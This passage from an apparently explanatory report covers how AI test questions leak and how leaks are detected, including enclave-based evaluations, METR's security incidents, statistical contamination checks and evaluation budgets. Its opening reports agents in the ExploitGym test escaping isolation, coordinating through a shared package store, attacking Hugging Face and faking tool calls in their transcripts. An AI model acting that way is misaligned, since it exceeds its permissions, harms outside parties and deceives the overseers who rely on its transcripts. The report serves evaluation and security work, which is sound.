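These precautions sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a misconfigured outside test environment gave Anthropic's models internet access. A more serious failure followed OpenAI's July 2026 test on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. According to the accounts that Angulo and colleagues compare, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging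 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI first said that the agents had been trying to get the test solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. But according to both accounts, agents had already worked out the answers without breaking into anything, because the benchmark's published code showed how to generate them.

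Angulo and colleagues also recommend that test authors publish the procedure for generating questions, so that anyone can make fresh ones. This is sensible if a solver who knows the procedure still has to do the task, but ExploitGym shows that authors should first check whether the code gives away a shortcut to the answers.

The investigators also estimated that more than 7% of the agents' transcripts contained deliberately faked tool calls, which made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. An evaluator therefore can't rely on these transcripts and should also monitor network traffic from outside the test machine. The evaluator can also plant marker strings in the answer key to make stolen copies easy to recognise.

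### Developers' servers and people who know the questions

When an evaluator tests a model on a company's servers, the company receives every question as readable text. It may log the questions and later train on them. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test examples from 263 data sets by testing closed models through their web interfaces.

The usual safeguard is a contract in which the company promises not to keep the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on Google's behalf that such agreements "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious technical report to which all three also contributed, points out that these agreements depend on trust, and that even a system designed to keep no logs could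 leak questions by accident. The evaluator would probably not find out about such a leak.

Safety tests can trigger AI companies' abuse detection, because thousands of requests for dangerous information look like an attack. MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium that runs benchmarks, therefore makes agreements with the companies to let its test prompts through (MLCommons, 2026). Each company then knows which requests belong to the test and could treat them differently.

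Contracts are also the main protection against leaks through people. Writers, reviewers, graders and funders may all see test material, and any of them might later join an AI company or paste a question into a chatbot. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems. The best precaution is to show each person as little as possible. If 100 people each write 120 of a test's 12,000 questions and see no others, one careless writer can expose at most 1% of the test.

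### AILuminate's reserve

MLCommons combines several of these safeguards in AILuminate, a test of how safely chatbots respond to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard. For each language it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, with 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons says it drew both sets from the same pool and balanced them so that a system should score about the same on each. A company that takes the official test receives its grades but can't see which prompts its system failed. MLCommons also keeps the grading model secret.

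Because the sets are balanced, evaluators can notice when a developer has trained on the practice prompts. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 1% of the practice prompts and 1.5% of the private ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so a gap of half a point is very unlikely to be chance. But if the private prompts had leaked too, the gap would shrink and the chatbot would look safer than it is.

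The "private" set is really semi-private. Its prompts can leak because they can pass through the servers of the company being tested. MLCommons asks companies not to record the prompts.

MLCommons therefore holds further prompts in reserve. It plans to replace a prompt when measurements show that it no longer separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and then to check whether the remaining set still covers every hazard and level of difficulty. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade, although it scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, compared with a median of 5 across the 26 benchmarks covered.

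Contractors wrote the first set of prompts, but for the new prompts MLCommons plans to add volunteers from its member organisations and approved members of the public. This should make the prompts more varied, and each writer's record will show when and how they wrote a prompt. However, more people will know part of the test, and employees of AI companies already take part in the consortium's work.

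### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, an evaluator can download them and run the test on its own machines, so nobody else sees the questions. Companies rarely allow this for their best models, because the weights are expensive to produce and a thief could misuse them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark. *Position* (2025) argues that effective outside testing needs mutual privacy, where each side can keep its secrets from the other, and that existing arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly.

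A double-blind evaluation is meant to keep the evaluator's and the developer's private information hidden from each other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two such tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

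Both tests used a secure enclave, isolated hardware that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The chipmaker builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages and publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signatures. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the running software. A user who knows the right fingerprint can compare it with the signed one before sending any data.

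Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. Each party uploads its code and secret material over an encrypted connection.
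5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this exchange.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should receive them. It then shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Under the design, a party can black out the sensitive passages. The evaluator can still approve the code because a program checks that these passages use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, and that none of those operations can send data out of the enclave.

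OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* and the technical report describe who had access to what:

| Party | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its own weights and code | The prompts and Gemini's responses |
| AVERI | The AILuminate prompts and Gemini's responses | The weights and some of Google's code |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts and Gemini's responses | The weights |

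AVERI alone decrypted and graded Gemini's responses. It then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and nobody published a score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but nothing about how safe Gemini is. Google could learn a little about the prompts from such a report, so an evaluator that tests repeatedly in an enclave still has to limit the detail it reports.

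The evaluators also had to trust several companies, including Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips. Anyone who obtained the chips' secret keys could fake the signatures. The lowest layers of the chips' software are closed, so users have to trust the makers for that code too.

The test required more trust in Google than the design intends. An enclave should be safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against its users, but here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test. This might not matter much by itself, because the encryption is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner, but Google's services also signed and verified the report containing the enclave's fingerprint. Outsiders could not check exactly what the fingerprint stood for by rebuilding an identical copy of the operating system from its source code. Some of the code that ran Gemini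 was also neither open to inspection nor restricted to the approved list, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work.

Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses, although half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code when it agreed to go ahead. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" therefore holds only if the hidden code and Google's verification service worked as intended. The pilot made an accidental leak into training data very unlikely. It also made deliberate copying much harder than on an ordinary server, but could not rule it out.

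A fingerprint of the software also doesn't prove that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. An evaluator could partly check this by asking both the enclave and the public service some unimportant questions and comparing the answers.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran in 2024. The trial involved no real secrets, since an old public model, GPT-2, stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology data set stood in for the institute's questions. Both sides could also read all the code. The 2026 pilot went further by using a commercial model, unpublished prompts and partly hidden code. But the earlier trial was stronger in one respect, because the company supplying the model did not also host and check the test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and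 Microsoft and NVIDIA verified it.

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the computing took only 71 seconds of that. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and put the extra computing at less than 5%. Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot used a single graphics processor to run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was the cheapest model in its family and more than a year old. The biggest models need many linked processors, and *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between them could reveal details of a model.

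### The evaluator's own security

Even if an evaluator keeps its questions from developers, attackers can still steal them. METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described two attacks on its systems that year. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but considers both attacks near-misses.

The first began in March with a researcher's personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write an app for managing agents and put it online behind a login page, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent on it for the key to METR's account with an AI company. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of that company's models.

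METR was slow to notice the theft because its normal tests also use a lot of computing and produce many error messages. The company had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The theft exposed only public models because METR keeps sensitive material separate from ordinary work, and this researcher had no access to it.

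In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to unreleased models. The attackers scanned its public services, tried passwords stolen elsewhere and sent staff fake messages. At the time, METR had accidentally left a database query service open to the public, and a bug made it possible to reach unpublished test results, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been in that database. The attackers tried the service briefly but apparently missed the bug. METR took the service offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. An independent security researcher eventually found it, and METR paid a reward.

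Neither attack is known to have exposed secret test questions. But records of how an agent did a task usually contain the task, so a stolen results database can expose a test as easily as a stolen question file. An evaluator should protect both equally well.

METR now keeps its public services on separate infrastructure from its internal data, so that a mistake in one doesn't expose the other. It also reviews any app that researchers want to put online, has made its access keys expire sooner, and has hired a head of security. The UK government's AI Security Institute published an update in October 2026 on how it had also tightened the security of its tests of advanced models, and on the work that remained.

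## Checking whether a test has leaked

An evaluator who suspects a leak can search a model's training data for the test questions, examine the probabilities the model assigns to them, or study its answers. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data, so they usually have to rely on its answers, which give the least direct evidence.

| What the checker needs | Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
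|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for shared word sequences | Copied questions | Reworded or translated questions |
| Probabilities | Membership test | Text that is unusually predictable for the model | Most text the model saw only once |
| Probabilities | Order test | A test file copied whole, several times over | Single copies and shuffled questions |
| Answers | Comparison of old and new questions | Inflated scores | Leaks that don't change the score |
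| Answers | Memory probe | Details the model could hardly have guessed | Anything the model doesn't repeat |

### Searching the training data

The usual search cuts each question into overlapping runs of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) and counts how many also occur in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. To find texts the models had not seen, it discarded any text with 20% or more of its runs in the training data. An earlier benchmark had set that limit at 80%.

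The choice of limit affects which questions count as leaked. A question of 50 tokens contains 38 runs of 13 consecutive tokens. If 10 of those runs occur in the training data, the overlap is 26%, which counts as a leak under the stricter limit but not under the looser one. Rewording can hide a leak under either limit, because changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens leaves no run of 13 intact and reduces the overlap to zero.

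The search also raises false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Almost every model has trained on Wikipedia, so a search will find the passages even if the questions and answers never leaked.

Pictures need a different measure of similarity. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked public collections of brain scans used to train and test tumour detectors in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. A standard image-matching method wrongly flagged 93% of the test pictures in a clean set of chest X-rays, because scans of the same body part look alike. They switched to comparing shrunken pictures pixel by pixel, which flagged none of the X-rays. In the most popular brain-scan collection, 460 of the 1,600 test pictures (28.8%) had a near-duplicate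 among the training pictures.

They then trained nine types of neural network on the official training pictures and scored them on the test with and without the 460 leaked pictures. Removing the leaked pictures raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The best network scored 95.0% both times. If it had got all the leaked pictures right by memorising them, it would have scored about 93% on the rest, so memorisation probably didn't help it much.

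Removing duplicates doesn't make the test sound. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test pictures to a patient, and for 192 of them the training set contained another picture of the same patient. These are different pictures, so removing duplicates leaves them in place. The tumour and no-tumour pictures also came from different sources. A simple program that used only file properties, such as size and compression settings, told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy, while the best network reached 98.9%. The networks weren't given the file properties, and nobody has shown that they relied on traces of the source in the pixels. But a score on this test can't rule that out, and removing every duplicate wouldn't lower it.

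The checker has to decide what counts as the same material. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared patient and hospital codes across public collections of tissue slides. One widely used training set included every patient in a test called WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA's own training set shared no patients with the test, but it covered all the same hospitals. A model can recognise a hospital by how its laboratory stains and scans tissue.

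### Membership tests

A membership test uses the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens to estimate whether the text was in its training data. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Min-K%, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log probabilities of the *k*% of tokens that the model rated least likely. It leaves out the rest because many tokens are easy to predict even in an unfamiliar text.

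Suppose a question has ten tokens and *k* is 20, so the method uses the two lowest probabilities. Their average logarithm is −4.26 if they are 0.01 and 0.02, and −1.96 if they are 0.1 and 0.2. The model is more likely to have seen the question in the second case, because the average is higher. To choose a cut-off, the checker still needs examples of similar text that the model has seen and examples that it hasn't.

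Researchers measure these tests by AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 overall but only 0.57 on text from the first and largest stage of training. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

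An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation based on a single question. If the scores for seen and unseen text follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions catches only about 16% of leaked ones. In a test with 100 leaked questions and 900 clean ones, this cut-off would flag about 16 leaked questions and 45 clean ones.

These tests do so badly on large language models for several reasons. A model trained on a huge amount of text can predict many sentences it has never seen, and a single question leaves only a faint trace. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data. Seen and unseen text also overlap. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which found near-random results for most methods and kinds of text, reports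 that over 30% of the seven-word runs in the supposedly unseen texts in its Wikipedia and arXiv samples also occurred in the training data.

Weak methods don't fully explain the failures. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many extra models for comparison, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Model size alone doesn't explain the failures either, since Shi and colleagues got better results as OLMo 2 grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, with little further gain at 32 billion.

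Some early successes came from badly chosen comparisons. Several benchmarks used "seen" texts from before 2017 and "unseen" texts from after 2023, so a method could do well by recognising newer material. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

### Pooling many questions

An evaluator usually wants to know whether a whole test leaked, which is easier to detect than the leak of a single question because weak signals from many questions add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, work on language models only when applied to many documents at once. The checker compares the average membership score of the suspect questions with that of similar questions the model can't have seen.

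Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share such a comparison can be expected to find:

smallest share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.68 means that *e* is about 0.66, so a check of 1,000 questions can detect a leak of about 12% or more. The minimum detectable leak rises to 38% with 100 questions at the same AUC, and to 32% with 1,000 questions and an AUC of 0.57.

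These are rough figures. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula gave the wrong number of questions in all nine settings where they checked it directly, because the approximation is inaccurate for small samples. They got safer estimates by simulating the planned test.

The comparison questions cause even more trouble. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three pooled methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The most promising method was right in 28 of 32 cases when the comparison text closely matched the suspect text. It did worse when used to identify which parts of three public benchmarks OLMo 2 had trained on, with 12 of 18 answers correct. Always answering "no" would have got 15 right. The method wrongly flagged two benchmarks, probably because their training and test questions differ in style or difficulty.

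The owner of a held-out test can avoid this problem more easily than an outsider. If the owner randomly sets aside some of the questions at the start and never shows them to any model, those questions form a matched comparison group. But the owner has to run the check on its own machines, or the comparison questions will leak too.

### The order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to check for leaks without comparison questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model should not assign that order a higher probability than any other unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have memorised which question follows which.

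The checker joins the questions in the published order and records the probability the model assigns to the whole text, then repeats this for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles get a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If none of 99 shuffles does, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A clean model would produce a result this extreme only once in 100 tests. The chance of a leak also depends on how likely one was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that chance is 99%.

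With *m* shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 groups of questions. For each group, they compared the published order with the average of its shuffles, then tested whether the published order did better across the groups.

They tested this by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten benchmark files. The method easily detected all seven files that appeared at least ten times, but missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable when a file appeared about four times.

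Oren and colleagues then ran the method on five public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They treat this result as borderline because they report 38 p-values, and 38 independent tests of clean models would produce at least one that low about 4% of the time.

The order test fails if the஀questions aren't in an arbitrary order, for instance because similar ones sit next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files, and they urge test authors to shuffle their questions before publication. The order test is also poorly suited to private sets. If a company receives the questions one at a time during an evaluation, its records may not preserve any particular order, in which case the order test would miss a model trained on them.

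### Comparing old questions with new ones

Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities these methods need. A checker who sees only a model's answers can write new questions that match the old ones and compare scores on the two sets, as researchers did when they rebuilt the ImageNet test.

Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,000 old questions and 74% on 1,000 new ones. The 6-point gap has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 9.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A leak of 23% of the old questions would account for the whole gap, assuming the model always gets leaked questions right and would get 74% on old questions it hadn't seen.

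A model may score lower on new questions than on the old test even if the old test hasn't leaked. The new questions may be harder, or more of their answer keys may be wrong. If 7.5% of the new keys are wrong and the old ones are all correct, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74% on the new set. The developer may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of the model that did best on the old test. An evaluator can check for a difference in difficulty by running models released before the old test, which should do equally well on both sets if the sets are equally hard. Testing many models also helps, because harder questions should lower every model's score on the new set, while a leak should raise only some models' scores on the old one.

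*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new test modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Scale AI had people write new problems without help from AI. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team then matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

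The matching seems to have worked well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, or whose training data does, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. With sets of this size and scores near 80%, the margin of error on a gap is about 3 points, so the largest drops are too big to be chance. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models reasoned well enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The ceiling on scores probably matters too, since a model that can get 95% without a leak has only 5 points to gain from one.

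Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops gave the old problems higher probabilities, as models that had memorised them would. The rank correlation was only 0.36 (the abstract gives this figure as the squared correlation). One model had a large drop despite giving the old problems fairly low probabilities. Its developers had trained it with feedback from a second model, which may have passed on GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data but showed almost no drop. Showing that a test has leaked and showing that a score is inflated therefore require separate evidence.

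Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff is cheaper than writing a matched set, but the result is harder to interpret. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, built medical questions from published case reports. GPT-5 got 45.0% of the older cases right and scored nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its cutoff. They attribute such gaps both to leaked cases and to outdated medical knowledge. Outdated knowledge could produce a gap even if the model had seen none of the questions, so a gap alone doesn't show that the test leaked.

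### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model fixes a real bug in public software and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and leaks as the reasons.

OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct fixes. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6% on the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

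The first sign of a leak was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" option that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that introduced the option. This alone is weak evidence of a leak, since the option appears in public release notes that a programmer might also have read.

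OpenAI then tested whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's identification number.

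This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to check for that in the clearest cases. The probe is weak evidence of how much the leak raised scores, because OpenAI published examples without counting how many tasks each model could recall. OpenAI also didn't probe the models on bugs from the same software that aren't in the benchmark. The models might recall those fixes just as well, because developers train on public code.

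OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where its probe had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, a problem that a leak check doesn't test for.

### The 2026 audit of agent leaderboards

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) supplied the comparison that OpenAI's probe lacked. They matched 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bugs of similar age and size from the same software. They gave a model each bug report, but not the code, and asked it to name the files that needed changing. A model that remembers the benchmark should do better on the benchmark's bugs than on the matched ones.

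Many bug reports name the faulty file, which makes the question trivial. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair if either report named the faulty file, and dropped one more because its two reports described the same bug, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points with a similarly wide interval.

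A larger sample would be hard to get. Judging by the width of that interval, the auditors would need about 345 usable pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. If screening again removed half the pairs, they would have to start with nearly 700, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks. Even a clear gap might not come from a leak, because the makers of SWE-bench Verified picked bugs with unusually clear descriptions.

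The other half of the audit covered nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on public benchmarks. For each set-up, Yang and colleagues asked whether answers could have reached the model in training, through searches during the test, or through the test software. They could not rule out any of these routes for any set-up. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, where the test software had let material such as tasks or reference answers into prompts, examples or the agent's surrounding code. One of these leaks was in an older version.

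Reading the code uncovered these incidents, which none of the methods that look for traces of training would have found. Classifying them still required judgement, and the two reviewers agreed on the type and status of incidents in only four of the nine set-ups before discussing their differences.

### What a clean result means

A check may find nothing because nothing leaked or because the check was too weak. The order test missed every file that appeared once in the training data. A pooled membership test on 1,000 questions could easily miss a leak of 5%. The brain-scan networks showed no inflated scores even though more than a quarter of the test pictures had leaked. A checker should therefore report the smallest leak the method would probably have caught, for example "We found no leak, and would have had an 80% chance of finding one that affected 12% of the questions".

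A checker can estimate that figure by leaking some questions on purpose, as Oren and colleagues did with their ten files. With enough computing power, the checker can train a small open model on a known share of the questions and see whether the method detects the leak. The result is only a guide, because a larger commercial model may memorise more or less than the small one.

A clean result also applies only to one model at one time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a later web crawl can contaminate a test that was clean when checked. It recommends recording exactly what the checker looked for, what access the method needed, how it was calibrated, its false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

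### What a developer would have to disclose

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical checks can't yet replace openness about where training data came from. A developer could settle most disputes by letting an outsider search the data, as anyone can with OLMo 2. If it won't allow that, it would need to disclose at least the following:

- the sources and collection dates for every stage of training, including text that other models generated and any data behind a model that gave feedback;
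- how it searched for test questions, including reworded ones, and how many it found;
- the model's score with and without those questions;
- whether it kept or trained on questions that evaluators had sent through its servers;
- whether it used scores on the test to choose between versions of the model.

Angulo and colleagues have published a disclosure template for benchmark contamination. Few developers of commercial models would disclose everything it asks for, since their choice of data is a trade secret and may expose them to copyright claims. Outsiders would also have to trust that the answers were complete.

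A developer can't search its data for the questions in a private test, because it isn't allowed to see them. Instead, the evaluator could turn each 13-token run in the test into a short code and send only the codes. The developer would do the same to its own data and count the matches, learning only about runs it already had. This would catch exact copies but not reworded questions. It would also show the developer which parts of its data match the test, so the evaluator should retire any question that matches.

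## Budgeting for a test and its replacement

A held-out test costs money to build, run and keep secret. AI systems also improve so quickly that many tests soon stop showing differences between the best ones, so a yearly budget has to include part of the cost of the next test.

### What each part costs

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, links the cost of developing a test to the amount of data it needs and the cost of hiring experts to supply it. Humanity's Last Exam gives some idea of what experts cost. Its $500,000 prize pool offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an average of about $910 per winning question. The average over all 2,500 public questions is only $200, because most contributors worked for the chance of a prize and co-authorship of the paper. The writers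 of a secret test get less publicity, so its owner should expect to pay for every question.

Reviewing costs less per question, but there are more questions to review. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made about 70,000 attempts to write questions that AI systems would fail, and about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers. Reading them all once, at three to five minutes each, takes 650 to 1,080 hours. Such short reviews miss many problems, and Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

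Human baselines, the scores that people get on the same tasks, become expensive when the tasks are long. For RE-Bench, a METR test with seven research engineering tasks, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At $100 an hour, their time would cost up to about $57,000.

The most detailed public accounts of computing costs are for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. This covered 21,730 attempts at single tasks, at about $1.84 each. The average cost of running one model through a benchmark ranged from $13 for a set of data analysis tasks to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, a set of web browsing tasks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out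 of Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000. Higher spending didn't reliably lead to a better score. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one set of browsing tools cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, but their scores were only two percentage points apart.

The leaderboard has grown since then, but it is still missing results because of cost. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 attempts by 54 models, only nine of which have results on every benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. The paper took these costs from the leaderboard's own records, which by then included additional runs, so Hugging Face is wrong to treat the total as an independent reproduction of the original $40,000.

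In most of these runs, each agent attempted each task once. Agents are inconsistent, and Hugging Face cites a customer service test on which the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Giving every agent eight attempts at each task would have raised the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Staff time is harder to price. Before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared evaluation software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. AI companies then changed their interfaces without warning, which broke parts of the software. The team also had to discard one set of results it had already paid for, after finding test examples in the agent's prompts. There are few published figures for evaluators' security spending, but a single lapse can be expensive, as when about $600,000 worth of computing was stolen from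 METR's account.

### The price of longer tasks

A system may answer a short question in a few minutes, but an agent can work on one task for hours, and every step costs money.

| Test | Task | System | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer a question | Claude Fable 5 | about $1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mostly long agent tasks, from nine tests | Claude Fable 5.2 | $26.54 |
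| MLE-Bench | Enter a data science contest, with 24 hours of computing | OpenAI's o1-preview | about $73 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a research paper, with 12 hours of computing | OpenAI's o1 | about $475 |

The first figure, about $2,200, is what Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, spent on the whole exam in June. The second, from November, comes from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which also gives an average time of 44 minutes per task. Both costs were the highest among the models the company compared. The other two figures are Hugging Face's estimates, and they use models from 2024, so a current system might cost more or less.

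Running fewer questions can lower the cost of a test. For tests with short answers, Hugging Face cites research that reduced computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the method in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish them. A new private test has no earlier attempts to select by, so its owner would have to pay for some full runs first, then repeat the selection as systems improve and the selected tasks become easy.

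### A worked budget for 500 questions

Suppose an evaluator wants a private test of 500 expert-written questions and will run ten systems on it each year. The budget below compares short questions with medium agent tasks, like those in the Intelligence Index, and long ones like PaperBench's. It assumes the following:

- Experts cost $100 an hour.
- Writing takes 6 hours for each short question that survives review, 20 for a medium task and 60 for a long one, including discarded drafts.
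- Review takes 2, 6 and 16 hours per question respectively, shared between two experts.
- For the human baseline, one expert attempts each of 100 randomly chosen questions, taking 1, 4 or 40 hours.
- Each system attempts every question three times. That makes 15,000 attempts a year, at $1, $26.54 or $475 each.
- Two people run the short test and three run either agent test, at $150,000 each with overheads.
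- Security costs $50,000 a year.
- The evaluator replaces the whole test every two years, so each year bears half the cost of writing, review and baselines.

| Yearly cost | Short questions | Medium agent tasks | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
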